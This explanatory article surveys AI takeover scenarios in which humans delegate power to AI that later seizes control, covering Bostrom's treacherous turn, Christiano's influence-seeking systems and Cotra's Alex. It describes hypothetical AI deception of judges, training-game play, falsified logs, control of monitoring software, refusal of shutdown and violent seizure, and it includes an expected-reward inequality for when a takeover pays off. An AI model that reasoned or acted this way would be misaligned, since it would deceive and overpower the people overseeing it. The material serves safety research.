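# AI takeover scenarios in which humans first delegate power to AI and the AI then seizes the rest

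## What the two stages are and where the idea comes from

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most important decisions, and humans cannot reverse this. Several of the best-known accounts of how this might happen share two stages. First, people hand AI systems more and more of the work of running a society, including research, industry, weapons and advice to governments, because the systems do that work well and cheaply. Later, the systems suddenly remove whatever control humans still have. The writers, mostly AI safety researchers, offer these accounts chiefly as arguments in story form. To tell a story, they have to say who does what and in which order, so readers can look for the step that seems wrong.

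### Delegation and seizure

Delegation means that humans knowingly give AI systems tasks, authority or physical means, usually for profit, convenience or military advantage. A family delegates in this way when it lets a bookkeeper pay bills from its account. A seizure is an act by which AI systems take or secure power against human wishes, by force, sabotage or open refusal. The bookkeeper would do this on a small scale by changing the account's passwords and refusing to hand them over.

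Delegation and seizure can each happen without the other. Airlines have left much of the flying to autopilots for decades, and no autopilot has tried to seize control of a plane. An AI that nobody had put in charge of anything might also escape from a laboratory and seize power.

An AI's control is revocable if humans are still able to take it back. The point of no return is the moment after which they no longer can, whether or not they notice. Humans can pass that point because an AI seizes power, or simply because they have come to depend on it. For example, a ministry may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system long after the last official who could do the system's job has retired. If the AI then seized power, humans would already have lost the ability to recover control.

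Delegation is dangerous in these scenarios because the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Similarly, a salesperson hired to look after customers may care only about commission, and nobody can tell as long as satisfied customers buy more.

Writers disagree about whether a takeover has to involve force. In a 2021 post, the researchers Clarke and Martin counted any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most important decisions. By that definition, AI could take over solely through humans handing it power, even if humans formally stayed in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a narrower definition, which requires the AI to be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

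### Bostrom's picture: one AI, preparing in secret

Of the two stages, the seizure has been written about for longer. Its standard form comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He described a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts against humans once it expects to win.

An AI can switch from cooperating to seizing power without its goals changing. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, explains the switch by a threshold of capability. Below it, an agent gets more by trading and cooperating than by fighting, and its operators could shut it down or alter its goals if it looked hostile. Once the agent passes the threshold, it can take what it wants and resist being stopped. A long record of good behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of how an AI will behave later.

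Bostrom's own version includes more delegation than people tend to remember. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, begins with years in which AI systems come to run trains, cars, household robots and autonomous military vehicles. Accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Meanwhile, a research group tests a different system, a "seed AI" that can improve itself, in a sandbox (a sealed test environment). It behaves better and better, so the researchers let it out, and it strikes.

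The AI that attacks was never in charge of the trains or the military vehicles, so it has to find its own means of winning. The years of automation help it because the public has stopped worrying and large industries have strong reasons to continue.

Bostrom also warned against seeing the turn only as a plot to survive. An AI might accept being shut down, or even malfunction in a reassuring way, if it expected this to make the engineers trust its successor more. A turn can also begin without a plan. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It does this by being helpful and making money, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to do that without being stopped, it hides the idea.

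The technical term for "strong enough" is decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority over all rivals combined to impose one's will on them. Bostrom defined it as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term is now also used in arguments about states, and *counter considerations on ai arms races* uses it for the claim that AI could give one superpower this advantage over the others.

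Chapter 6 of Bostrom's book, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* covers, describes a single AI that improves itself, prepares covertly, and only then acts in the open. Readers were already questioning the covert stage in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide in the same series. One reader cited Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred people with better technology can conquer an empire. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from epidemics, hostages and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote takeover scenarios of his own, replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them.

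In the same discussion, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (10,000 times its budget is ten trillion dollars), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought a firm that did become economically dominant would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking everyone else's. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

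### Later writers: the preparation happens in the open

Much of the later literature tries to do without a sudden leap in capability. Tom Adamczewski traced this change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). On Adamczewski's reading, *Superintelligence* relies on the leap for three of its claims: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that trial and error will not solve alignment, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Christiano and Grace describe misalignment without the leap. In their version, AI systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose influence over what happens.

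If AI capability grows smoothly rather than in a sudden leap, there should be a period in which AI systems are bad at deception, try it anyway and get caught. These scenarios then need a reason why people would not fix the problem at that point. One answer, from a commenter on Adamczewski's summary, is that misalignment is easier to notice than to fix, and that a weak misaligned system may be "aligned enough" to be worth using. If that is right, people could keep delegating to AI systems they know are misaligned. This is a guess about how firms and governments behave, and most of the two-stage scenarios rely on it at some point.

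The two stages appear together, briefly, as early as 2016 in Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, which lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. Three are sudden: a new algorithm arrives when powerful hardware is already plentiful, machines design ever faster machines, or an AI designs ever smarter AIs. The fourth is slow. Employers replace workers wherever a machine is cheaper, each round of automation leaves bottlenecks that only a more adaptable system can clear, and the incentive to build such systems and turn things over to them grows each time. Sotala adds that the slow route does not exclude the sudden ones, because an AI that gradually acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

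Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also gives reasons why someone might release such a system. The obvious one is competitive pressure. The others are criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, as when the person deciding is close to death. Formal release may not be necessary if an AI is "officially only giving a corporation advice" but the advice has never been wrong and no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

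Delegation leaves a misaligned AI with less to hide. Bostrom's AI must hide both its goals and its preparations, because it is gathering resources nobody agreed to give it. A system that firms and ministries have installed on purpose gets computers, money and authority through ordinary contracts, so it has to hide only its goals. Christiano calls one such case an influence-seeking system, which behaves well because good behaviour gains it influence, like a junior politician who does favours to win office. The longer such a system waits, the more power people may hand over to it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* points out that a digital system does not age and can plan over spans no human would think relevant.

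The most valuable thing humans could hand over is probably a robot economy, meaning factories, mines, power plants and robots that can maintain and expand themselves with little or no human labour. An AI that got rid of humans before it had such an economy would lose the people who keep the electricity on.

### Seven scenarios, sorted

By 2021 there were so many AI takeover scenarios that people had trouble telling them apart. In "Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios", Clarke and Martin compared seven of them and found that three variables were enough to distinguish them. The first is whether AI capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one AI takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train the system towards the wrong target, such as fewer reported crimes when they wanted fewer crimes, and the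 system pursues that target. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal during training, whatever the target was.

Clarke and Martin use "Brain-in-a-box" for the story most readers took from Bostrom's book. Christiano wrote three of the others (both parts of "What failure looks like" and "Another (outer) alignment failure story"), Andrew Critch wrote "Flash economy" and "Production Web", and Kokotajlo wrote the remaining one. Clarke and Martin's three variables don't include delegation or seizure, so the two right-hand columns below are based on the plots of the stories.

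| Scenario | Capability growth | AIs taking over | Misalignment | Broad delegation first? | Sudden act against humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | No | Yes |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Several | Outer | Yes, within about a year | No clear one |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Yes | No |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Yes | Yes, late |
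| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Yes | No |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Yes | Yes |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | Yes | Yes |

Three of the seven stories have both stages, and capabilities grow gradually in all three. That makes sense because people need time to install AI systems across an economy, though the handover in "Flash economy" takes only about a year. The kind of misalignment affects the seizure more than the handover. A system trained to make the world look good to its overseers has a reason to keep it looking good, and Clarke and Martin argue that such a system needs considerable sophistication before it can take control without the loss showing up in what those overseers measure. An inner-misaligned system only has to be sure that humans cannot take control back, so it can act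 earlier. In a second post, Clarke and Martin examined how much competitive pressure each story has to assume.

They also cited a survey that is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents estimated how likely each of these causes was: Bostrom's scenario, the two parts of Christiano's "What failure looks like", a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other". The median respondent put 50% in total on the first three. Of those three, only part 2 of Christiano's story has both stages, and respondents gave it 16% on average.

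These figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and they come from people who had already chosen to work on the problem. The respondents also disagreed with one another. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) declared the winner to be "nobody in particular". Still, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since entering the field. Experts still disagreed in 2025, when *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* set out to explain a "massive divergence" in their views on AI risk.

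Carlier and colleagues asked which story was most likely. A separate question is how much the first stage contributes to the second, which varies considerably between stories. In Bostrom's version, the seed AI could still strike without the self-driving trains and military robots, though people would perhaps be a little more suspicious of it. In Kokotajlo's imagined world war, there may be no takeover at all if the AI is not an adviser. Each scenario therefore needs an explanation of what the AI can do at the moment of seizure that it could not have done without the delegation.

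## Christiano's 2019 story: widespread automation ends in sudden breakdown

In 2019 Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* as an alternative to the picture of one powerful AI that takes its creators by surprise. He thought AI systems would probably be in use throughout the economy before anything went badly wrong. In Part I of the post, society gradually drifts away from what people want because AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In Part II, some of these systems also seek influence, and the decline ends in a sudden breakdown.

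Christiano was describing what happens if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. The story was not a forecast. He wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Part I: the slow decline

Machine learning works best when a computer can try many strategies and score the results, so it helps more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime. Christiano expected police forces, companies and legislatures to rely more and more on systems that improve measurable proxies for their goals. Eventually a police system might reduce reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

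People would notice some of this and correct the measures. As the world became more complicated, they would need machines to help make the corrections, and those machines would also be optimizing for a measurable target. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it resembles what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

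Part II starts from the same world, in which AI systems do most of the important work and humans cannot follow that work closely enough to tell a good system from one that only looks good.

### How influence-seeking systems come to power

Training an AI system is a search through a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do), in which the training process keeps the ones that score well and adjusts them further. At some point the search will probably reach policies that understand the world in detail. Some of these may be influence-seeking, and because they will also do their tasks well, developers cannot use the score alone to distinguish them from policies that do what the developers wanted.

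Christiano said he didn't know how often this would happen. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seekers could be common. But training changes a system a little at a time, and the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by scheming. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

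One reader objected by pointing to an AI system that had learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. The reader argued that if the system wanted influence, it should have raced properly to win its designers' trust. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, in the way that organisms good at spreading become common. He was less worried about a system working out that influence would help with the goal its designers had set.

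Developers could try to give more responsibility to the systems that seem honest and straightforward. Seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain responsibility, so an influence-seeker will work hard at it. In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fools the boss one week and the boss finds out the next, the boss can stop the trick by judging work over a month instead. Lengthening the review period looks like a good policy because it fixes every failure seen so far, but the failures that remain are slower or more elaborate than any the boss has caught.

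Punishing bad behaviour has a similar weakness. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) imagined an AI that wrecks a server and gets a low score for it. The AI might learn never to wreck servers, or it might learn that whenever it does something like this, it must prevent humans from entering a low score afterwards. Both lessons fit the training data, and Christiano said it was unclear which one the AI would learn.

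Society could also build safeguards to detect and suppress influence-seekers. Christiano called these "immune systems", and they work only as long as they can outthink the influence-seekers. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the safeguards must also be AI systems, and training them can also produce influence-seekers. Using more of them may not help. In the mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), extra copies of the same AI monitor catch none of the problems the first copy cannot detect. Only monitors that observe in a different way reduce that blind spot.

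Christiano's story includes some warnings, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when its operators try to shut it down. He expected people to understand the general danger but to have trouble judging its size, and the remedies might be expensive. If people dealt well with the small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

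### The threshold

The turning point in Christiano's story comes when humans "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning a failure of many automated systems at once. Recovery requires enough skilled people, spare equipment and working institutions to manage without the failed systems or to replace them. A society can lose these while all its automated systems are still working.

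Before the threshold, an influence-seeking system does best by behaving well, because its operators can still replace it. Once a general breakdown would leave humans unable to remove the surviving systems, such a system has more to gain from the breakdown than from continuing to behave well. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it can happen without the AI becoming any smarter, as long as people become more dependent on it.

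After crossing the threshold, humans could still avoid losing by rebuilding their ability to cope without the machines, provided the machines kept cooperating in the meantime. Christiano thought this would take a deliberate, large-scale effort and might be very expensive.

A society's ability to recover also varies over time. A country that could replace its failing systems in a quiet year might be unable to during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. Recovery will therefore probably first become impossible during such a crisis. The crisis can also start the failures by putting automated systems in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Each failure makes conditions more unusual for the remaining systems, and frightened people make mistakes too.

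In an invented example, AI systems run a country's power grid, freight and bank payments, and another advises the government in emergencies. During a border war, a cyberattack blacks out one province. The freight system has never dealt with a blackout this large and sends fuel to the wrong depots. The payment system detects a burst of unusual orders and freezes the fuel suppliers' accounts. The grid system is influence-seeking. Normally, engineers would replace it within hours of any odd behaviour, but now they have no fuel and no other system to switch to. It locks them out and keeps its own data centres running. The emergency adviser is also influence-seeking and has never exchanged a message with the grid system. It detects the lockout and urges ministers to give the remaining automated systems more authority until the crisis is over.

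The breakdown requires only that the AI systems depend on one another or share a weakness. No single AI is in charge, and nobody planned the sequence of events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure.

In the example, the freight and payment systems only malfunction, while the grid system and the adviser take advantage. Christiano's description of the cascade also mixes malfunction and strategy. The difference matters because people who survive a malfunction, however terrible, can in principle rebuild. Christiano thought his scenario differed from an ordinary disaster because powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and people could probably not get rid of them.

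One reader who came back to the post for concrete examples found it "all very vague" and ended up thinking the scenario less likely. The reader could not tell whether the AIs would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time. The complaint seems fair, because Christiano explains clearly why the systems' incentives would change but says little about how they would then stay in power.

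### An order that nobody carries out

Christiano also described a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government departments become more automated, leaders' control comes to depend on systems they do not understand. A military leader then gives an order that is ignored. The leader panics and tries to respond, but has to do so through the same institutions. By then, Christiano wrote, it may be too late to regain control.

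In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave a civilian example of the same condition. A very rich person gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and the person cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. By 2021 this gradual drift was the failure Christiano expected by default, because he thought that if things went wrong, humans would not be pushing back very hard. If they did push back, he expected something more like violent conflict, which might begin when people tried to turn the machines off and the machines refused.

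In this scenario, the AI systems may seize power in reaction to what humans do. They don't need to act suddenly while humans leave them alone, and whether they do depends partly on whether humans try to take back the power they delegated.

### The robot armies

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI risk, thought the post's use of the word "influence" misled people. The word sounds like persuasion, and readers could conclude that no robot armies seize control in these scenarios. Shulman pointed to a Vox article that summarised Part I as human irrelevance and took "influence" to mean social influence. In Shulman's reading, AI systems end up controlling or creating military force that even a united humanity could not beat.

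Christiano largely agreed. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He thought even Part I would lead to a robot takeover fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He had left this out because he thought all the decisions that mattered would have been made by the time robot armies were killing people.

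Christiano did not accept that the AIs would need to be able to defeat a united humanity. He expected failure to come before they could win an outright war, because things can fail in easier ways. He also worried that talk of robot armies would make human unity look like a solution, when it would only delay failure.

Shulman doubted that a partial loss like the one in Part I could last long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would go on to lose nearly everything. The exception he could imagine was a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control.

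Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, was concerned that one vivid story would crowd out the others, and listed five that it left out or underplayed:

- AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of humans settle space with their AIs' help and build utopias that are in fact terrible.
- AI-run companies merge, because AIs can coordinate more cheaply than people. Some countries let one AI run the whole economy for the sake of competitiveness, and it later turns on humanity.
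- AIs fix their values permanently so that they can merge more easily, and the values are bad ones.
- The older story of a sudden leap in capability turns out to be right after all.

Christiano replied that the merging companies and the sudden leap would make his scenario worse without changing its outline. He considered the other three separate problems, because they could occur even if AI systems were trying to do what people wanted. In the story of the merging companies, humans first delegate power to AI, which then seizes the rest. This story also avoids a difficulty in Christiano's scenario, because a single AI does not have to wait for others to join it.

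In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the story on different grounds, treating it as a claim about agents, meaning people or systems paid to act on someone else's behalf. Agents often keep some extra benefit for themselves, known as agency rents, because their employers cannot see everything they do. Economists have studied this at length and have not found that smarter agents are worse for their employers. Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old monarch, who would probably do better by choosing capable advisers.

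Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson put the objection to Christiano while writing *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. He replied that his story doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems become rich and influential through ordinary rents, and humans may become richer too. Humans end up worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict follows, whether a war or a race for scarce resources. Carlier and Davidson concluded that research on agency can help estimate how much AIs would gain from their work, but not what they would do with those gains. Hanson's evidence is therefore relevant to the delegation of power to AI, but it doesn't settle whether AI would then seize the rest.

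### When people can no longer take the work back

Filan asked Christiano why people could not just stop delegating to AI. Christiano's first reason was that there may be nobody else to give the work to. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, anyone who stops using it falls behind, and it may be very hard for everyone to agree to stop together.

The second reason is that people may not know whether things are going well until it is too late to act. Christiano imagined a world with 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. By default, the AI systems would also run most of the militaries that mattered. If they turned out to be disloyal, they might already have taken "the machinery by which you could have chosen to delegate to someone else", a much worse loss than some embezzled money.

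In the 2023 talk, Christiano went further and said that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over. By then they would be designing factories, running data centres, writing most code and watching one another for bad behaviour. In those futures, humans do not reach that stage until they have strong reason to believe the systems would not try to take over. He thought the world had not reached it in February 2023, and guessed that humanity would probably have been all right if every deep learning system had turned against people at once.

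Later that year Christiano was blunter with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He considered it very unlikely that humans would be ready to hand over the world by the time the technology arrived. He therefore thought developers should build AI only if they could leave that choice open.

### Why would they all defect at once?

The story is weakest where many AI systems turn on humans at the same time. The systems have different goals and would be rivals after the breakdown. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in a comment on the original post. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. Ngo noted that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

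Dai answered that a system might still prefer a catastrophe if it expected humans to take back its influence later, or if it could seize a lot of property in the confusion. He also pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became independent rulers without strong coordination. He thought today's leaders hold back because most of them would gain nothing from a coup. Ngo replied that the rebelling systems would have to coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

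In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, distinguished three ways humans could lose control to AI. One AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to do so by working together. Many AIs might also grab power within a limited period without any agreement, perhaps while fighting one another. Christiano's story can happen in this third way, so stopping the AIs from communicating would not be enough to prevent it.

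Carlsmith thought it highly unlikely that AIs would all choose the same moment to act without coordinating, but a sudden breakdown doesn't require exact timing. If two AIs go wrong six months apart, humans have time to deal with the first before the second acts, but a few days may not be enough. A war could make seizing power attractive to many AIs at once. One AI's open rebellion could do the same, because others might want a share of the spoils or fear tighter controls if it failed.

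In a similar 2023 account, Christiano compared the situation to a human revolt, which has two stable states. Either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel too. A shock, or a few early defections that others see, can tip the first state into the second. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defections it takes. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes a comparable threshold for social conventions, in which an established convention can collapse once a committed minority passes a critical size. Groups of AI agents form conventions in experiments, though switching to a new convention is far less risky than joining a revolt.

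AIs with different goals could still share an interest in this first step. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants to control its own scores would both benefit if humans could no longer switch them off. But they would disagree about what should happen next, and a system that expected to lose that struggle would have a reason to side with the humans. A revolt is therefore most plausible if the leading systems share a flaw, for instance because developers trained them in similar ways. Ngo's objection is much stronger if the systems vary widely and some are aligned and strong enough to resist.

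Impatient systems could give the others away by acting early. At the 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether AIs might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano said he would be surprised by anything so dramatic, but he expected smaller incidents, since some systems might be content to control a single computer for 30 seconds. He thought these incidents could be excellent evidence, but that it would be dangerous to use them as training examples of what not to do. Systems trained this way might learn that small attempts fail and that only a very big one is worth making. Those that would have acted early and alone would then wait with the rest.

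## Cotra's 2022 story: one company's AI scientist is deployed and then takes over

The takeover in Christiano's story requires many different AI systems to turn on humans within a short time. In Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the systems that take over are all copies of one model made by one company. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, follows the model from its training to an uprising or coup. She explains in much more detail than Christiano why ordinary training might produce an AI that would want to take over.

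### Magma, Alex and three assumptions

Cotra calls the company Magma and the model Alex. Magma wants an AI that can do whatever a scientist does at a desk, such as reading papers, writing code, designing chips and emailing colleagues. It trains Alex, a single large neural network, on many kinds of work and scores the results, partly with human judges and partly with automatic measures such as whether a program runs. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks.

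Cotra argued that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- Racing forward: companies build the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far: bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce an AI that advances science on its own, without a new training method.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday good behaviour, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

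She thought the assumption about scaling was plausible and adopted the other two for the sake of argument. In her experience, conversations about AI takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to work out first what would happen if they did very little.

Cotra also wrote that the story "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass". In the story, Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and keeps it off the internet until it is ready, and AI has hardly changed the outside world by then. Cotra expected slower progress, more specialised models, and years in which companies release models and keep training them on the job. She thought her main conclusions would still hold despite these complications. She chose the simple version partly because she had met machine-learning researchers who found it much more likely than she did but were less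 worried about AI systems seeking power.

### Playing the training game

Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at computers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, or reward. Alex might earn reward for solving a maths problem quickly, or for business advice that sounds sensible and works when someone follows it. It loses reward if the judges catch it lying or cheating. Magma's staff also look for bad behaviour, train against it, and test Alex again. Cotra expected this to work well enough that eventually no test the staff could devise would show Alex misbehaving.

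Training can reward Alex for deceiving its judges when they are wrong. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding this. Modern judges also have mistaken beliefs, can be charmed, and tend to overlook harms that are rare or thinly spread. Alex might therefore make Magma's supply chain a little more efficient every day while leaving it more exposed to a rare and very costly breakdown.

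To exploit such mistakes on purpose, Alex needs what Cotra calls situational awareness, an understanding of what it is, who has power over it and how they judge it. A dog that knows to steal food when nobody is looking has some of this, and a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner has more. Cotra expected Alex to have more than the lawyer, because Magma wants it to do machine-learning research and to work well with people.

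Alex can then "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people scoring it and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that earns more reward.

For example, suppose Alex does 1,000 training tasks, and the judges prefer a false answer on ten of them. An honest Alex gets full marks on 990 tasks, while an Alex that plays the training game gets full marks on all 1,000. If Magma finds and corrects the ten mistakes, the two score the same, so an honest Alex can at best tie. If Magma hires wiser judges or sets traps, Alex does best by learning what those judges overlook or how to recognise the traps.

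Cotra treated which strategy scores highest and which one training produces as separate questions, and the answers may differ. Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy, which training would settle on even if it earned slightly less reward. Cotra replied that this relies on a training process strong enough to create an AI scientist but too weak to find a strategy that predictably scores higher. That is a good answer if the gap in reward is large and regular. If the gap is only ten tasks in 1,000, the outcome may depend on details of training that there was little evidence about in 2022.

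Cotra worried that an Alex playing the training game has never learned to be simply honest and obedient, and Magma is about to give it much more freedom. The game is not catastrophic in itself, and students, employees and politicians play versions of it all the time.

### Millions of copies go to work

Once Alex passes its safety tests, Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. It can run so many because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. The copies have internet access and do research on chips, robots, AI training and anything else that makes Magma money. Magma may also let them make investments, hire people or operate machinery remotely if that would speed up the work.

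The copies' work then lets Magma run more copies. Better chip designs allow more of them to run for the same money, Magma spends its profits on more chips, and AI research makes each copy cheaper to run or better at thinking. The larger workforce does the next round of research faster. Cotra imagined decades of innovation happening within months. Magma's staff would struggle to keep up, like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened from then until 2022.

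The staff keep scoring the copies, and training continues on those scores. But the staff can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they rely on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off. Alex can improve those signs by doing good work or by altering the records. By now it has also written most of the software in the data centre, including whatever the staff use to check on it.

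### Why an AI that wants reward would seize control

Suppose training has made Alex want reward. While humans decide its scores, it can't always get the maximum, because training only works if better work scores higher than worse work, and human judges sometimes give low scores by mistake. If Alex controlled its own scores, it could keep them at the maximum. A successful takeover would therefore be worth more to it than obedience, and the risk of failure would be its main reason not to attempt one.

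Cotra made this argument in words, but it can also be written as a simple inequality. Let *H* be the reward Alex expects if humans stay in control, *T* its reward after a successful takeover, *F* its reward after a failed attempt, and *p* its chance of success. Alex expects to gain by trying if

*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *H*

If *H* is 80, *T* is 100 and *F* is 0, Alex should wait until its chance of success, *p*, is above 80%. As the copies become more numerous and capable, *p* rises. Rewarding Alex more for obedience raises the threshold, to 99% if *H* is 99, but *p* may eventually exceed that too.

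Cotra considered several things that wanting reward might mean for a deployed AI. If Alex wants a high number in Magma's records, it can seize the data centre and edit them. If it wants particular people to enter the number, it can take them hostage. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it can show them fake reports and logs. In each case it would also have to stop humans from regaining control, which might mean killing them.

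In Cotra's setup, Alex learns to maximise its reward only until the end of the current episode, meaning one attempt at a task. If Alex cares only about that reward, a takeover has to increase it before the episode ends. A copy with a few hours to fix a bug has little to gain from a takeover that will take three weeks. The argument that Alex would take over is much stronger for long projects, which are also the ones Magma most wants Alex to do.

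Cotra stressed that Alex would be generalising well if it took over in this way, because it would be applying what it had learned about getting reward to a new situation. It would not be malfunctioning like an image classifier that fails on dark photographs because it was trained on well-lit ones. She therefore didn't expect the problem to go away as models became more capable.

### An AI that wants something else

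Cotra thought training might well give Alex motives other than reward, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but left them wanting money, companionship and prestige. She argued that whatever Alex wanted, it could probably pursue that goal better if humans could no longer retrain or delete it.

Alex might sincerely want to help people. Cotra thought this somewhat more likely than a random goal, because a drive to help would earn reward early in training. But a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly would also earn reward then. Once Alex understands its situation, it has to play the training game to keep scoring well, whichever of these drives it has. An Alex that wants to help people would then behave identically in the laboratory to one that only wants to finish tasks quickly, so training would not favour the helpful one.

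Another hope is that most AI systems, like most people, would refuse to do great harm in pursuit of their goals. Cotra thought this comparison was unfair, because people living under the near-absolute control of a group with different values might rebel without being psychopaths. She thought an AI that accepted such control would be more like someone with Stockholm syndrome.

This part of her case is less convincing than the argument about reward. Magma cannot learn Alex's motives from its good behaviour in the laboratory, but that doesn't mean most motives would give Alex enough reason to go to war. An Alex with many mild preferences and a strong dislike of violence might put up with human control indefinitely, as most employees put up with a boss they would rather not have.

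### Which steps depend on deployment

Alex learns to play the training game in the laboratory, and may acquire its other motives there too. Deployment mainly affects its chance of succeeding in a takeover. Before deployment, Alex has no internet access, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version. Afterwards, it has a huge workforce, money and contact with the outside world, while the people supervising it understand less each month.

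Even so, Cotra did not think a takeover required deployment. She left out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, though she found it plausible and thought it made the real risk higher than in her story.

The delegation is also narrower than in Christiano's story. Magma hands over its research and parts of its business, and the takeover doesn't require anyone to put AI in charge of an army or a ministry first. Very fast research replaces the long period in which society comes to depend on AI. The copies are more likely to act together than Christiano's assorted systems, because they come from the same training and probably share its flaws. But they might not cooperate if each copy cares only about the score for its own task, since it would then have no particular reason to help the others get theirs.

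### Punishing a failed attempt may teach patience

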